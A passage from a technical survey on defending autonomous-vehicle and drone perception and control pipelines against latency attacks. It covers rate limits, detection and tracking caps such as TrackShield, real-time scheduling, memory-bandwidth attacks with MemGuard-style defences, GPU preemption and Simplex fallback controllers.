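- **A bucket for each client.** It allows 0.69 cloud requests a second, 1.5 times the normal rate, with a burst of 5.
- **Protected places.** Clients that haven't proved their identity can join the queue only while it is less than half full.
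- **Priority.** The cloud model processes requests from authenticated clients first, but it doesn't interrupt a request in progress.
- **An optional global bucket.** All unauthenticated clients together get 14.95 requests a second, with a burst of 20.

When the cloud rejects a request, the device uses the answer from its own small model. That answer adds no further delay but is more often wrong.

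When 25 attackers used one identity each, the individual buckets alone cut the 99th-percentile latency for authenticated clients from 1,736 to 252 ms. The attackers then split into 250 identities, each sending only one request to the cloud every 10 seconds. That was far below the individual limit, but the total was the same:

| Defence against 250 identities | Latency, authenticated clients | Latency, all legitimate clients | Legitimate unauthenticated requests refused |
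|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,738 ms | 1,738 ms | 0.8% |
| Individual buckets only | 1,730 ms | 1,729 ms | 1.8% |
| Priority only | 77 ms | 5,262 ms | 0.8% |
| Bounded Escalation, no global bucket | 77 ms | 1,600 ms | 2.8% |
| Bounded Escalation with global bucket | 72 ms | 85 ms | 52.1% |

These latencies are 99th percentiles and cover only the requests the cloud accepted. Giving authenticated clients priority protected them but made everyone else wait longer than with no defence. Only the global bucket shortened the wait for both groups, and it did so by refusing about half of the legitimate unauthenticated requests.

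Thirteen legitimate unauthenticated clients together sent about 6 requests a second to the cloud, and the attackers sent 25. The bucket admitted 14.95 of these 31, or 48%, without distinguishing legitimate requests from attack requests. The legitimate clients normally sent 46% of their images to the cloud, so about a quarter of all their images got the weaker answer. Gu and colleagues estimate that accuracy across all legitimate clients, authenticated or not, fell from 89.7% to 85.5%.

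A global bucket alone did nearly as well at this setting, with a latency of 94 ms for all legitimate clients. The other parts of the defence made more difference when the researchers raised the global limit to 32 requests a second. Latency for authenticated clients, again at the 99th percentile, was then 1,623 ms with the global bucket alone and 76 ms with the full defence.

The experiment used small everyday images, one cloud processor and no network delay, so the figures don't carry over directly to a vehicle. A carmaker could also avoid most of the refusals by authenticating every car in its fleet and rejecting unauthenticated clients. But Gu and colleagues assume that authenticated clients are harmless. If an attacker placed a pattern on a road that made the fleet's own cameras uncertain, the extra requests would come from authenticated cars, and giving those cars priority would not reduce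 the requests. Each car's bucket would still limit it, but enough cars on that road could overload the service.

Even a well-protected cloud model can answer too late because of the network. Tavori and colleagues cite measurements of a 5G connection with a median round trip of 68 ms and a 99th percentile of 3 seconds. Rate limits at the server can't shorten that delay, so the car has to be able to brake using its own model's output.

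## Can the work caused by each input be capped?

A limit inside the pipeline can cap the work caused by each camera frame by restricting how many candidate boxes, detections or tracks a stage has to process. It only protects a stage if it is applied before the stage's computationally heavy step. A rate limit can't prevent a normal number of frames from creating too much work, because it only counts inputs.

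### Admission caps and emission caps

An admission cap limits the items that enter a stage, which bounds that stage's work. An emission cap limits the items that leave a stage, which bounds only the work of later stages. Suppose an attack makes a detector produce 20,000 candidate boxes, none of which overlap:

| Limit | Comparisons in NMS | Boxes sent to the tracker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 million | 20,000 |
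| 1,000 candidates before NMS | 500,000 | 1,000 |
| 300 detections, applied after NMS finishes | 200 million | 300 |
| 300 detections, with NMS stopping at the 300th | 6 million | 300 |

Gu and colleagues explain in their survey that Ultralytics' widely used YOLO software works like the third row, running NMS on all the candidates before cutting the list to 300. The limit of 10 detections tested in *Latency NMS Attacks* is also an emission cap.

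The Ultralytics software has an admission cap too, but its default is 30,000 candidates. YOLOv5 can produce only 25,200, so the cap never takes effect.

A lower cap on the number of candidate boxes passed to NMS could remove most of the delay. In the Overload tests, more than 20,000 false boxes raised YOLOv5s's time on a Jetson NX from 23 to 230 ms. If the added time grows with the square of the number of boxes, about 4,400 boxes would use up the 10 ms of slack before a 33 ms deadline, while a cap of 1,000 would limit the added time to about 0.5 ms. That cap is still well above the roughly 100 candidates YOLOv5s had in the unaltered images of the Groundswell test. These are estimates, because Gu and colleagues found no published test of NMS time under attack with different caps.

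A cap on the number of items bounds the running time only if the time per item is also bounded. The software in the CP-FREEZER tests passed at most 1,000 boxes to NMS by default, yet some frames took several seconds. Engineers therefore have to time each stage at its cap, on the vehicle's own hardware.

The stages' combined running time at their caps must also fit within the deadline. If five stages can each take 12 ms at their caps, the pipeline can take 60 ms and miss a 50 ms deadline even though no stage exceeds its cap.

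For a planner that generates text, a token limit caps both the output and the work of generating it.

Another option is to stop a stage when it has run for too long. The Ultralytics software has such a time limit, but it only skips the remaining images in a batch. A vehicle that processes one frame at a time would still wait for the slow frame.

### How TrackShield limits the tracker

Because false tracks can build up even when detections are limited, the defence in *TrackShield* puts admission caps inside the tracker. The researchers built it for ByteTrack, which matches tracks with detections in three steps, and capped both sides of each step:

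| Matching step | Tracks admitted | Detections admitted | Possible pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident detections with existing tracks | 24 | 20 | 480 |
| Second attempt for tracks still unmatched | 4 | 19 | 76 |
| Remaining detections with unconfirmed tracks | 2 | 4 | 8 |

The tracker therefore never compares more than 564 pairs per frame. Without the caps, the roughly 1,678 tracks that SlowTrack created and up to 500 detections could produce about 840,000 pairs in a single step.

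The researchers set each cap just above the 99th percentile of the counts in ordinary footage. If the number of candidates exceeds a cap, TrackShield admits the detections with the highest confidence and the tracks with the longest match history.

These caps are always active. A separate monitor looks for signs of an attack in six quantities:

- the number of tracks in memory
- the growth in that number since the last frame
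- the number of detections that match no track
- the number of tracks multiplied by the number of detections
- the share of tracks that find a match
- the share of detections that find a match

The monitor learns what is normal for the current scene, since 12 tracks would be unusual on an empty road but not at a busy junction. It uses counts instead of running times so that an overheated chip or another busy program doesn't cause a false alarm.

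When a frame looks abnormal, TrackShield admits at most 15 new tracks. If at least three of the last five frames look abnormal, it also deletes tracks that meet two of three conditions: they are less than three frames old, have fewer than two matches, or have a confidence below 0.3. Every new track meets the first two conditions, so this rule deletes all new tracks, including those of real objects.

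### What TrackShield achieved

The researchers tested TrackShield on a Jetson AGX Orin with recorded video from MOT17, a collection used to test pedestrian tracking. The last column gives the share of frames that took longer than 50 ms:

| Condition | Average tracks in memory | Average tracking time | 99th-percentile pipeline latency | Deadlines missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 20.5 | 3.27 ms | 41.4 ms | 0% |
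| No attack, full defence | 20.5 | 4.35 ms | 42.4 ms | 0% |
| Attack, no defence | 1,677.7 | 139.90 ms | 190.9 ms | 100% |
| Attack, monitor's responses only | 365.0 | 44.18 ms | 94.6 ms | 100% |
| Attack, matching caps only | 489.7 | 12.62 ms | 58.4 ms | 79.6% |
| Attack, full defence | 1.8 | 6.27 ms | 48.8 ms | 0.7% |

The matching caps removed most of the delay, but the pipeline still missed four out of every five deadlines. Tracks that the caps exclude from matching stay in memory, so the tracker still has to predict their positions and update its records. In the version of ByteTrack tested, an active track that the caps exclude never expires. The number of tracks therefore kept growing during the test, and a longer attack could have caused more delay. Deleting suspicious tracks solved this problem.

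Even with the full defence, the 99th-percentile latency was only 1.2 ms below the deadline. The defence reduced tracking time by a factor of 23 to 27 in the six recordings where the attack worked.

The researchers also tried a partial version of TrackShield with a tracker that compares objects' appearance, a step called re-identification. The attack increased this tracker's average time per frame to 26.65 seconds, and the defence reduced it only to 10.94 seconds. Re-identification took 10.85 of those 10.94 seconds because it processed every detection before the caps applied. A cap between the detector and the tracker, like the one tested with TrackFlood, would limit that work.

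All these tests used attack images made for the undefended tracker. An attacker who designed new images against TrackShield could not push matching above 564 pairs, but could target re-identification or another uncapped step. The attacker could also try to avoid triggering the monitor. If that worked, only the matching caps would remain, which did not keep the pipeline on time by themselves in the tests.

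### Fast tracking that misses almost everything

TrackShield keeps the tracker fast under attack but doesn't make it accurate. In a separate test on 400 frames, the researchers compared its output with 12,075 hand-labelled boxes around real people:

| Condition | Real boxes missed | False boxes reported |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 3,860 | 1,175 |
| No attack, full defence | 4,007 | 1,162 |
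| Attack, no defence | 8,263 | 189,508 |
| Attack, full defence | 12,047 | 36 |

Without an attack, the defence lowered MOTA, a standard tracking score, from 57.6 to 56.5. A perfect score is 100, and missed boxes, false boxes and mistaken identities reduce it.

Under attack, the defended tracker found only 28 of the 12,075 real boxes, or about one every 14 frames. The undefended tracker found 3,812, mixed in with an average of 474 false boxes per frame. With the deletion rule changed to spare new tracks, the tracker still missed more than 95% of the real boxes.

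The researchers argue that a poor result delivered on time at least gives a fallback system the chance to respond. The fallback can do so only if the tracker reports that it is under attack. Without that warning, a planner that received a nearly empty list of tracks could treat a crowded street as clear and accelerate.

The defence can also do harm when the attack barely works. In a seventh recording, the attack increased the average number of tracks only from 41.5 to 50.2 and the pipeline's latency by 6%. TrackShield then cut the number of tracks to 4.0. An attacker who couldn't slow the tracker might therefore still be able to make the defence delete the tracks of real objects.

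A more sensitive monitor would make this worse. Even without an attack, the tracker missed 9,938 of the 12,075 real boxes at the lowest alarm threshold tested.

### Training a detector to ignore false objects

Some defences try to prevent the false objects from appearing. In *Can't Slow Me Down*, Wang and colleagues used adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data so that the detector learns to resist the attacks. They focused on the background, where attacks create false objects most easily.

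They also adapt the training to the hardware by estimating how many candidates a particular processor can handle before the deadline. They then train the detector to keep the average number of candidates during an attack below that limit. A single frame can still exceed the limit, since the training targets only the average.

Their speed tests, in which retraining raised the frame rate under attack from 13 to 43 a second, used PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs. The cost in accuracy was much greater on BDD, a collection of driving images. The table shows average precision, a measure of detection accuracy from 0 to 100:

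| Detector and images | No attack, before retraining | No attack, after | Overload attack, before | Overload attack, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s, everyday | 73.3 | 68.9 | 4.5 | 53.3 |
| YOLOv5s, driving | 50.7 | 34.6 | 4.7 | 26.5 |
| YOLOv8s, everyday | 82.5 | 72.6 | 7.7 | 66.5 |
| YOLOv8s, driving | 53.4 | 39.3 | 5.7 | 36.0 |

Retraining reduced YOLOv5s's accuracy on driving images by almost a third even without an attack. A car would have this lower accuracy on every journey, whereas a well-chosen admission cap has no effect on most frames. But retraining preserved far more accuracy under attack than TrackShield did, though the two studies used different attacks and measures. A manufacturer could use retraining to remove most false objects and a cap to limit the work caused by the rest.

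### Resizing and cleaning the image

Software can also alter each image before detection to try to disrupt the attacker's pattern. In *Beyond PhantomSponges*, Schoof, Koffas and colleagues (2024) randomly resized the images and cut NMS time by 90% on an attacked YOLOv5-large model. Resizing does not cap the work, however, because a stronger attack could still make NMS take longer.

Purification with an image-generating model brought the number of boxes back to normal in the EVADE tests. Those tests did not measure latency, so they don't show whether purification saves more time than it takes.

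Attackers can often adapt to such filters. In the GateDrain experiments, Gu and colleagues tested 12 filter settings, including random resizing and added noise. Under attack, the small classifier sent 99.9% of images to the cloud, and the strongest JPEG setting lowered that share to 85.6%. When the researchers redesigned the attack for each filter, the share returned to at least 99.8% every time.

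The filters also made ordinary images harder to classify. The strongest ones reduced the small classifier's accuracy by up to 6.1 percentage points and increased the share of ordinary images sent to the cloud by up to 7.5 points, so filtering can add some of the extra work it is meant to prevent. The filters were tested with a classifier and might do better or worse with a detector. The 12 settings did not include purification with an image-generating model.

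False objects that resemble normal scenery may be especially hard to remove. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) used realistic changes to road scenes, such as shadows and textures, to make mapping software report road boundaries that did not exist. JPEG compression removed only 7% of the false boundaries, a median filter (which smooths out isolated pixels) removed 32%, and purification removed about 78%. The attack aimed to corrupt the map rather than cause delay, but an attack on NMS could perhaps use similar changes.

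### Which objects to keep

A crowd can exceed a cap without an attack. If 60 people are crossing a street and the tracker accepts only 20 detections, it ignores 40 people. Wang and colleagues object to fixed limits in general because a high limit lets false objects through and a low one rejects real ones.

Limits based on ordinary footage help only if that footage resembles the roads where the vehicle will drive. The researchers set TrackShield's limits using the same recordings they tested it on, and at least one limit still took effect on 11% of attack-free frames. Limits measured on quiet streets would take effect far more often in a city centre.

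When a cap takes effect, the software needs a rule for choosing which objects to keep. TrackShield ranks detections by confidence, as TrackFlood's cap does, so under both, confident false objects can push out real ones. Confidence is also a poor guide to danger, since a child partly hidden behind a parked car may get a low score. TrackShield also gives priority to long-established tracks, which protects objects it already follows but not someone who has just stepped into the road.

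Ranking objects by distance is better but can still put them in the wrong order. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s, 10 m behind a van moving at the same speed. A pedestrian is standing in the road 25 m ahead of the car, in a part of the lane that the van doesn't block. The van is closer, but the car isn't gaining on it and would reach the pedestrian in 1.7 seconds. Ranking objects by time to collision would put the pedestrian first.

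An attacker could try to exploit this rule too, by creating large false boxes low in the image. Camera systems often estimate distance from a box's size and position, so these boxes could appear to be the most urgent objects. Measuring distance separately with lidar or radar would make this harder. The software could also reserve places in the tracker for objects that a second sensor confirms.

Other researchers apply the same idea before detection, by analysing the most important parts of an image first. A conventional detector uses as much computation on the sky as on the road ahead. Real-time systems researchers call this a form of priority inversion, because unimportant work delays important work. *CSRAP* (2025) builds on this research by packing the important regions into a smaller image, which takes less time to process. *A Survey of Real-time Scheduling on Accelerator-based Heterogeneous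 Architecture* (2025) describes another system that analyses critical regions in more detail than the rest while meeting its deadlines. It also covers RTScale, which shrinks images to save time and accounts for some losing more accuracy than others.

These methods need a quick way to find the important regions before the detector analyses the image. An attacker who can make every region look important can still overload the detector, so the total area it processes needs a limit.

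### Networks that can stop early

An anytime network can stop at any moment and still return a usable result, which generally improves the longer the network runs. *You Only Look Once at Anytime (AnytimeYOLO)* (Kuhse, Buschjäger and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with a contract algorithm, which receives a time budget before it starts and may have no valid result if interrupted early. A contract algorithm works well if the software knows how much time it has, but an anytime network can also cope if another program unexpectedly takes over the processor.

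An anytime network can stop at a time limit, however difficult the image seems, whereas the early-exit networks that DeepSloth attacked stop early only if their confidence is high enough.

Kuhse and colleagues added such stopping points to YOLOv9. On an A100 graphics processor, the unmodified medium-sized network took about 10 ms and reached an average precision of 67.6. One modified version produced a new result at least every 2.2 ms and reached 67.3 if it ran to the end. Another produced a new result at least every 1.6 ms and was more accurate in the early stages, but its final average precision was 65.7.

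Those times leave out the final calculations that turn the network's intermediate data into boxes. If the software allows a short delay after the stop signal, the network does these calculations only once. If the software needs a result immediately, the network has to do them at every stopping point, which can take longer than running the rest of the network.

Stopping a graphics processor is also difficult because software normally queues many layers of a network in advance and can't cancel them afterward. Kuhse and colleagues suggest splitting the network into chunks and checking for a stop signal between them, but this makes a complete run slower. They did not test their networks under attack. Boxes from an early stopping point would still have to go through NMS, so an anytime version of YOLOv9 would also need an admission cap.

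## Can scheduling and isolation protect the control task?

Caps limit the work each input can cause, but several tasks near their caps can still add up to more work than the computer can finish on time. The scheduler, the part of the operating system that chooses which program runs next, then determines which task is late. The control task, which steers a car or keeps a drone level, usually needs little computing time, so a good scheduler should be able to protect it even in an overload.

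### How long a task can wait

Many real-time systems use fixed-priority scheduling. Each task has a priority, and the processor always runs the most important task that is ready, interrupting a less important one if necessary. Engineers use response-time analysis to calculate the longest time $R$ from when a task becomes ready to when it finishes:

$$R = C + B + \sum_j \left\lceil \frac{R}{T_j} \right\rceil C_j$$

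- $C$ is the task's own worst-case execution time.
- $B$ is blocking, the longest time that a less important task can hold it up, for example by using data that both need.
- The sum covers all the more important tasks. Task $j$ needs up to $C_j$ of computing time and becomes ready at most once every $T_j$.
- The brackets mean rounding up, so $\lceil R/T_j \rceil$ is the number of times that task $j$ can run first.

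$R$ appears on both sides because the longer a task waits, the more often the others can interrupt it. To solve the equation, engineers substitute $R = C + B$ into the right-hand side, calculate a new $R$, and repeat with each new value until it stops changing.

Suppose a control task needs 2 ms every 10 ms and must finish before its next run. Packet handling has a higher priority, and during a flood it takes 0.9 ms of every millisecond. With no blocking, the first step gives 2 + 2 × 0.9 = 3.8 ms, the next gives 2 + 4 × 0.9 = 5.6 ms, and the result settles at

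$$R = 2 + 20 \times 0.9 = 20 \text{ ms}$$

The control task misses its deadline by 10 ms. The delay would grow in later runs, because the two tasks together demand 110% of the processor's time.

A sporadic server prevents this by limiting packet handling to, say, 3 ms in any 10 ms. The control task then finishes within 2 + 3 = 5 ms, however many packets arrive. Unlike a rate limit, the server limits processor time, so it still works if each packet takes longer to handle. Excess packets, which could include genuine sensor data, wait or are dropped.

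A deferrable server is simpler than a sporadic server, but it restores the full 3 ms allowance at fixed times. An attacker could use 3 ms just before a renewal and another 3 ms just after it, and the control task would take 8 ms. A sporadic server prevents this by restoring time only 10 ms after the packets began to use it.

Blocking can undo this protection. If a less important program holds data for 6 ms while the control task waits for it, the control task's response time rises from 5 to 14 ms. The wait adds 6 ms, and packet handling adds the other 3 ms because it runs a second time before the control task finishes.

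### Reserving processor time

A sporadic server is a kind of reservation server, which gives a task a budget of processor time that renews regularly. Linux offers reservations through a scheduling class called SCHED_DEADLINE. Reservations can contain work amplification as well as floods. Suppose a tracker has a budget of 40 ms in every 100 ms, and an attack increases the processor time it needs to 140 ms per frame. Its result then arrives after roughly 300 ms, but the other tasks keep their own budgets.

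A reservation doesn't always supply time when a task needs it. A budget of 2 ms every 10 ms could arrive at the start of one period and the end of the next, leaving a gap of 16 ms. If the reservation isn't synchronised with the control task, guaranteeing 2 ms in any 10 ms requires a budget of 2 ms every 6 ms, which uses a third of the processor instead of a fifth.

Mixed-criticality scheduling wastes less processor time than reserving enough for every task's worst case. It gives each important task two time estimates, one that is nearly always enough and a more cautious one. Suppose a control task usually needs at most 2 ms in every 10 ms but might need 5 ms, and a mapping program needs 6 ms. The worst case adds up to 11 ms, so the processor can't guarantee enough time for both. A mixed-criticality scheduler runs both and suspends the mapping program if the control task exceeds 2 ms.

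An attacker who can make an important task run long can therefore shut down less important ones. Developers have to decide whether to rank perception below control, where an overload in the control software could leave the vehicle without new detections, or level with it, which could let a scene that increases perception's workload suspend all lower-ranked tasks.

ROS-Llama, a tool for ROS 2, measures the running system and adjusts its Linux scheduling reservations to meet latency goals. According to *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2*, the developer specifies a goal for each critical chain of tasks and which chains to sacrifice first in an overload. On a small wheeled robot under load, the tool controlled latency better than the default Linux scheduler.

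### The default ROS 2 executor

Linux can schedule only the threads it knows about, and one ROS 2 thread often does several jobs. ROS 2 programs consist of callbacks, functions that run when a message arrives or a timer expires. An executor runs many callbacks in one thread, so Linux can't give one of them priority over another. In most releases from 2020 to 2024, the default executor works in rounds:

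1. It collects the callbacks that are ready into a list, with at most one run of each.
2. It runs timers first, then message callbacks, mostly in the order in which the program created them.
3. It finishes each callback before starting the next.
4. It looks for newly ready callbacks only when the list is empty.

Suppose a steering callback on a timer shares an executor with a tracker that takes 5 ms and a predictor that takes 20 ms. If the timer expires just after the executor has made its list, steering waits up to 25 ms. If an attack raises the tracker's time to 140 ms, as SlowTrack did in the TrackShield tests, steering waits up to 160 ms. With a 30 ms timer, the steering callback would also miss several runs, because the list holds only one of its runs at a time.

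This design limits the effect of flooding one topic. The topic's callback runs once per round no matter how many messages arrive, so a 5 ms callback adds at most 5 ms to each round. The multi-threaded executor is less predictable. Teper and colleagues, whose work the survey covers, found that it can keep postponing a low-priority callback whenever higher-priority ones become ready.

Developers can avoid much of the problem by giving the steering callback its own executor and thread, which Linux can then prioritise. The survey notes that dedicated threads aren't always practical in a complex system. It also describes executors that follow conventional real-time rules, including these:

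| Executor | Which callback runs first | Can a more urgent callback interrupt? | Last public code change, as of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PiCAS | Highest fixed priority | No | February 2023 |
| Modified events executor (Teper and colleagues) | Fixed priority or earliest deadline | No | March 2025 |
| One thread per callback (Wilson and colleagues) | Earliest deadline | Yes | February 2025 |
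| ROS-RT (Liu and colleagues) | Fixed priority or earliest deadline | Yes | May 2025 |

These are research projects, and some target old versions of ROS 2, so a manufacturer using them would have to maintain the code. Even a better executor doesn't control the threads that deliver messages, so an urgent steering message can still wait behind unimportant work if those threads have low priority.

### Attacks from another processor core

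A control task can run late even when it has a processor core to itself, because cores on the same chip usually share a cache (a small, fast memory for recently used data) and the connection to main memory. Response-time analysis treats the task's execution time $C$ as fixed, but memory traffic from other cores can make it many times larger.

Bechtel and Yun (2019), in *Denial-of-Service Attacks on Shared Cache in Multicore*, ran a victim program on one core of a Raspberry Pi 3 and attacking programs with no special privileges on the other three. The attacking programs wrote so much data that they filled the shared cache's internal buffers. A cache with full buffers rejects every request, even for data it already holds.

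| Victim program | Largest slowdown |
|---|---|
| Test program designed to read the shared cache constantly | 346 times |
| Computer-vision programs | 81 times |
| Small embedded programs | 5.4 times |

The small programs slowed down least because most of their data fit in their core's private cache. A simple controller would probably be more like them than like the vision programs. But even a slowdown of 5.4 times would stretch a 2 ms control task to 10.8 ms, enough to miss a 10 ms deadline on an otherwise idle core.

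Cache partitioning gives each core its own part of the cache, so other cores can't push out its data. In these tests, it cut the victim's cache miss rate from 20% to 0.3% but barely changed the slowdown, because all the cores still shared the buffers. During the attack, seven of the eight realistic programs ran more slowly with partitioning than without it.

The effect also depended on the chip, and a newer processor is not necessarily safer. The same attack did not significantly slow the older Raspberry Pi 2, whose cores fetch data in advance less aggressively.

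*Memory-Aware Denial-of-Service Attacks on Shared Cache in Multicore Real-Time Systems* (Bechtel and Yun, 2020) describes a stronger version of the attack that also slows main memory. Main memory consists of banks that can work in parallel, but requests for different rows of the same bank must take turns. The attack targets a single bank, which keeps the cache blocked for longer. It slowed a victim on an Odroid XU4, another small computer, by up to 111 times, compared with just over 20 times for the earlier attack.

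Cache banks have a similar weakness. *Per-Bank Bandwidth Regulation of Shared Last-Level Cache for Real-Time Systems* (Sullivan, Manley and colleagues, 2024) reports that attackers on a Raspberry Pi 4 slowed a victim by 8.7 times when they shared a cache bank with it, but not at all when they used different banks.

### Why a small amount of traffic is enough

A single memory bank is slow even on powerful hardware. Sullivan, Mamandipoor and colleagues (2026), in *Per-Bank Memory Bandwidth Regulation for Predictable and Performant Real-Time Systems*, calculated how much data memory can deliver if every request needs a different row of the same bank. Each request transfers 64 bytes, and the bank needs about 60 nanoseconds between rows:

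$$\frac{64 \text{ bytes}}{60 \text{ ns}} \approx 1.07 \text{ GB/s}$$

The worst-case memory bandwidth measured on a Jetson AGX Orin was 1.04 GB/s, about 0.5% of the advertised peak of 204.8 GB/s. Newer memory has more banks, which raises the peak, but each bank takes about as long to change rows as before.

An attacker who concentrates on one memory bank can cause severe delays with little traffic. On a Raspberry Pi 5, attackers writing less than 440 MB/s slowed a victim by a factor of 88, although the memory's peak rate was 17.1 GB/s. Attackers who spread their reads over all the banks used the most bandwidth and did the least harm, so a monitor that flags heavy memory use could miss the worst attack.

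*SBA* (Mamandipoor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a similar attack on Intel and AMD desktops and servers that needs no special privileges or advance knowledge of how the memory is organised. The attack used less than 1 GB/s and slowed some memory-intensive programs, including language models generating text, by more than 1,000 times. Some proposed driving planners also generate text, but the tests did not include computers built for vehicles.

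All these attacks require running a program on the victim's computer. An attacker could get one there through a third-party app, a compromised update or a flaw in networked software. The program doesn't need access to the controller's data, so isolation that only protects data would not stop it.

### Limiting memory traffic

MemGuard, a widely studied defence, gives each core a memory traffic budget for each short period. A core that uses up its budget has to wait for the next period. With a budget of 100 MB/s and a period of 1 ms, a core can transfer 100 kilobytes per period, or about 1,560 requests of 64 bytes.

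Bechtel and Yun extended MemGuard to limit writes separately from reads, since writes caused most of the slowdown in the 2019 attack. With limits of 500 MB/s for reads and 50 MB/s for writes, the test program's slowdown fell from about 345 times to 1.2 times. Most ordinary programs ran at nearly full speed under the same limits. In *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018), Chen, Feng and colleagues report that a flying drone under a memory attack crashed without MemGuard but recovered with it.

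A shorter period stops bursts sooner but interrupts programs more often. Earlier work on MemPol, a rival system, reported that MemGuard made a program 1.79 times slower with a period of 32 microseconds, even when the program never reached its limit. Chen, Yun and Mancuso (2026), in *Revisiting MemGuard Overhead*, traced most of that slowdown to an old version that handled every core's timer on the core running the test program. With a newer version, the program was 1.09 times slower.

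The budget itself can cause a much larger slowdown. To protect a victim from a single-bank attack in simulation, Sullivan and colleagues had to limit the other cores to 53 MB/s. Reading one uncompressed 1920 by 1080 colour image from memory at that rate takes about 0.12 seconds, so the defence would make a perception program on those cores late. The 2024 cache study cites earlier work in which software limits on cache traffic slowed the restricted programs by a factor of up to 300.

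Sullivan and colleagues therefore propose a separate budget for each memory bank. An attacker who concentrates on one bank soon reaches that bank's limit, while a program that spreads its requests over eight banks can transfer nearly eight times as much. In simulation, ordinary programs ran 5.74 times faster on average than with a single overall limit, and the victim was protected about as well. The design would need a new chip, though it adds less than 0.5% to the chip's area and lowers its top clock speed by 3%.

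In tests by Mamandipoor and colleagues, Intel's existing hardware limit on memory bandwidth failed to stop the attack even at its strictest setting. AMD's could be set low enough, but it couldn't identify the attacker and might also slow harmless programs. IQ-MemGuard, their alternative for Intel processors, uses long queues in the memory system, rather than heavy traffic, as the sign of an attack. It reduced a language model's slowdown to about 8% by limiting the suspected source to 32 MB/s.

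The main evidence for both the attacks and MemGuard comes from closely connected researchers. Heechul Yun co-wrote all the attack studies above and the reassessment of MemGuard, though the reassessment also involved researchers who had worked on MemPol.

### Sharing a graphics processor

A graphics processor creates a different scheduling problem because it can't always interrupt work immediately. It runs a neural network as a series of small programs called kernels, each divided into blocks. *GCAPS* (2024) explains that Nvidia's processors can interrupt general computing work only between blocks. The driver also gives programs turns without regard to their operating-system priority, so adding unimportant programs can delay urgent ones.

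Blocking, the $B$ in the response-time formula, is the time a task waits for a running block to finish. Suppose a lane-finding network needs 8 ms and becomes ready just after another network starts a 15 ms piece of work that can't be interrupted. The lane finder then finishes 23 ms after becoming ready. If the other network's work came in 1 ms pieces, the lane finder could finish in about 9 ms.

*Unleashing the Power of Preemptive Priority-based Scheduling for Real-Time GPU Tasks* (2024) changed the driver on Nvidia's Jetson computers so that urgent programs could take over the graphics processor. The share of test workloads that could provably meet all their deadlines rose by up to 40%.

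More recent work has tried to control the graphics processor without changing its driver software. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UrgenGo*, collected sensor data on a self-driving bus and replayed it through ten chains of tasks, including object detection, positioning and route planning. Giving a task high priority protected it only to a limited extent. When a high-priority 2D object detector shared the processor with a less important 3D detector, the 2D detector's 95th-percentile latency still rose by 30%.

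UrgenGo estimates how much slack each chain will have if nothing else delays it. It gives chains with little slack a higher priority and briefly holds back kernels from the others. On a Jetson AGX Orin, with deadlines of 60 or 120 ms, the schedulers missed these shares of deadlines:

| Scheduler | Deadlines missed |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's default | 29.9% |
| dCUDA, which takes turns between groups of tasks | 20.6% |
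| PAAM, which uses fixed priorities | 20.1% |
| UrgenGo | 7.8% |

This is a large improvement, but a task that runs 15 times a second and misses 7.8% of its deadlines would still be late more than once a second on average. Zhu and colleagues aimed to reduce missed deadlines, not to guarantee that none occur.

The UrgenGo paper also does not test an attack, which could use the system's priority rule to delay other tasks. If a scene makes one chain take longer, the chain's slack shrinks and UrgenGo raises its priority. The chain could then take time from other chains until its own deadline passes, when UrgenGo lowers its priority again. A limit on each chain's total time would restrict this delay.

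### Delays before the graphics processor starts

The main processor normally starts each round of inference, so a slowdown there can delay a network even if the graphics processor is free. Sinha, Choudhury and colleagues at Nvidia measured this delay in *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems* (2026). They reserved a core for the program that started inference and ran heavy disk and memory workloads on other cores.

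Four of the five image classifiers varied by 1 to 2 ms between their fastest and slowest runs. The fifth varied by 98 ms, although it typically took only 0.8 ms. A single stall of that length would make the classifier miss about three frames from a camera running at 30 frames a second. The background programs were ordinary test workloads, not an attack designed to cause delay.

Sinha and colleagues avoided these delays by keeping the whole loop on the graphics processor, which checks for new data, runs the network and sends the result without waiting for the main processor. In workstation tests under the same background load, the difference between the fastest and slowest run was at most 0.086 ms. On IGX Thor, a computer for embedded systems, having the main processor constantly check for finished work did about as well on a small test task, but it kept a core busy.

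Developers can also give each program a fixed share of the graphics processor's computing units. A language model then can't take a detector's units, but the detector can't use other programs' idle units either. The programs still share the processor's cache and memory. Sinha and colleagues did not control competition for these, so another program could still slow a network that had its own computing units.

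### A punctual controller with old data

Scheduling can keep the controller running on time, but the controller may still act on old data. If an attack slows perception to one result per second, a controller that runs every 10 ms issues 100 commands based on each result.

Reserving more processor time for perception helps if other programs are slowing it down, but perception will still miss its deadline if each frame needs more work than the hardware can do in time. A tracker that needs 140 ms on one core will miss a 100 ms deadline even if it has that core to itself. The controller therefore has to check the age of the sensor data behind each result, and it needs a safe action for when that data is too old.

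## What should take over when inference is late?

When the newest result is too old to use, another controller has to drive or fly until perception recovers. Engineers commonly use the Simplex architecture for this. It has three parts:

- The main controller handles normal driving or flight. It is capable but too complex to verify fully, and it may rely on neural networks.
- The safety controller can do little more than slow the vehicle, stop it or keep a drone level. It is simple enough to test exhaustively or prove correct.
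- The monitor checks the vehicle's state and selects which controller's commands reach the motors.

The monitor can switch to the backup controller without identifying why the main one failed, whether the cause was an attack, a software fault or an overheated chip. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends Simplex for systems with learned components because complete verification of realistic ones still isn't feasible.

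### When to switch

The monitor has to switch to the safety controller while that controller can still save the vehicle. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) calls a state recoverable if the safety controller can take over in that state and keep the vehicle within the safety limits from then on. A drone that flies towards a wall at 10 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s² needs 6.25 m to stop. At 5 m from the wall, it hasn't hit anything yet, but its state is no longer recoverable.

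The monitor also has to allow for its own delay. Suppose it can take up to $t_w$ seconds to detect a fault and switch, and in that time a faulty main controller accelerates towards the wall at $a_m$. The drone covers extra distance and then has to brake from a higher speed, so the monitor must act while the distance to the wall is still at least

$$x = v t_w + \frac{a_m t_w^2}{2} + \frac{(v + a_m t_w)^2}{2a}$$

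where $v$ is the drone's speed and $a$ its braking deceleration. If the drone can accelerate as hard as it brakes:

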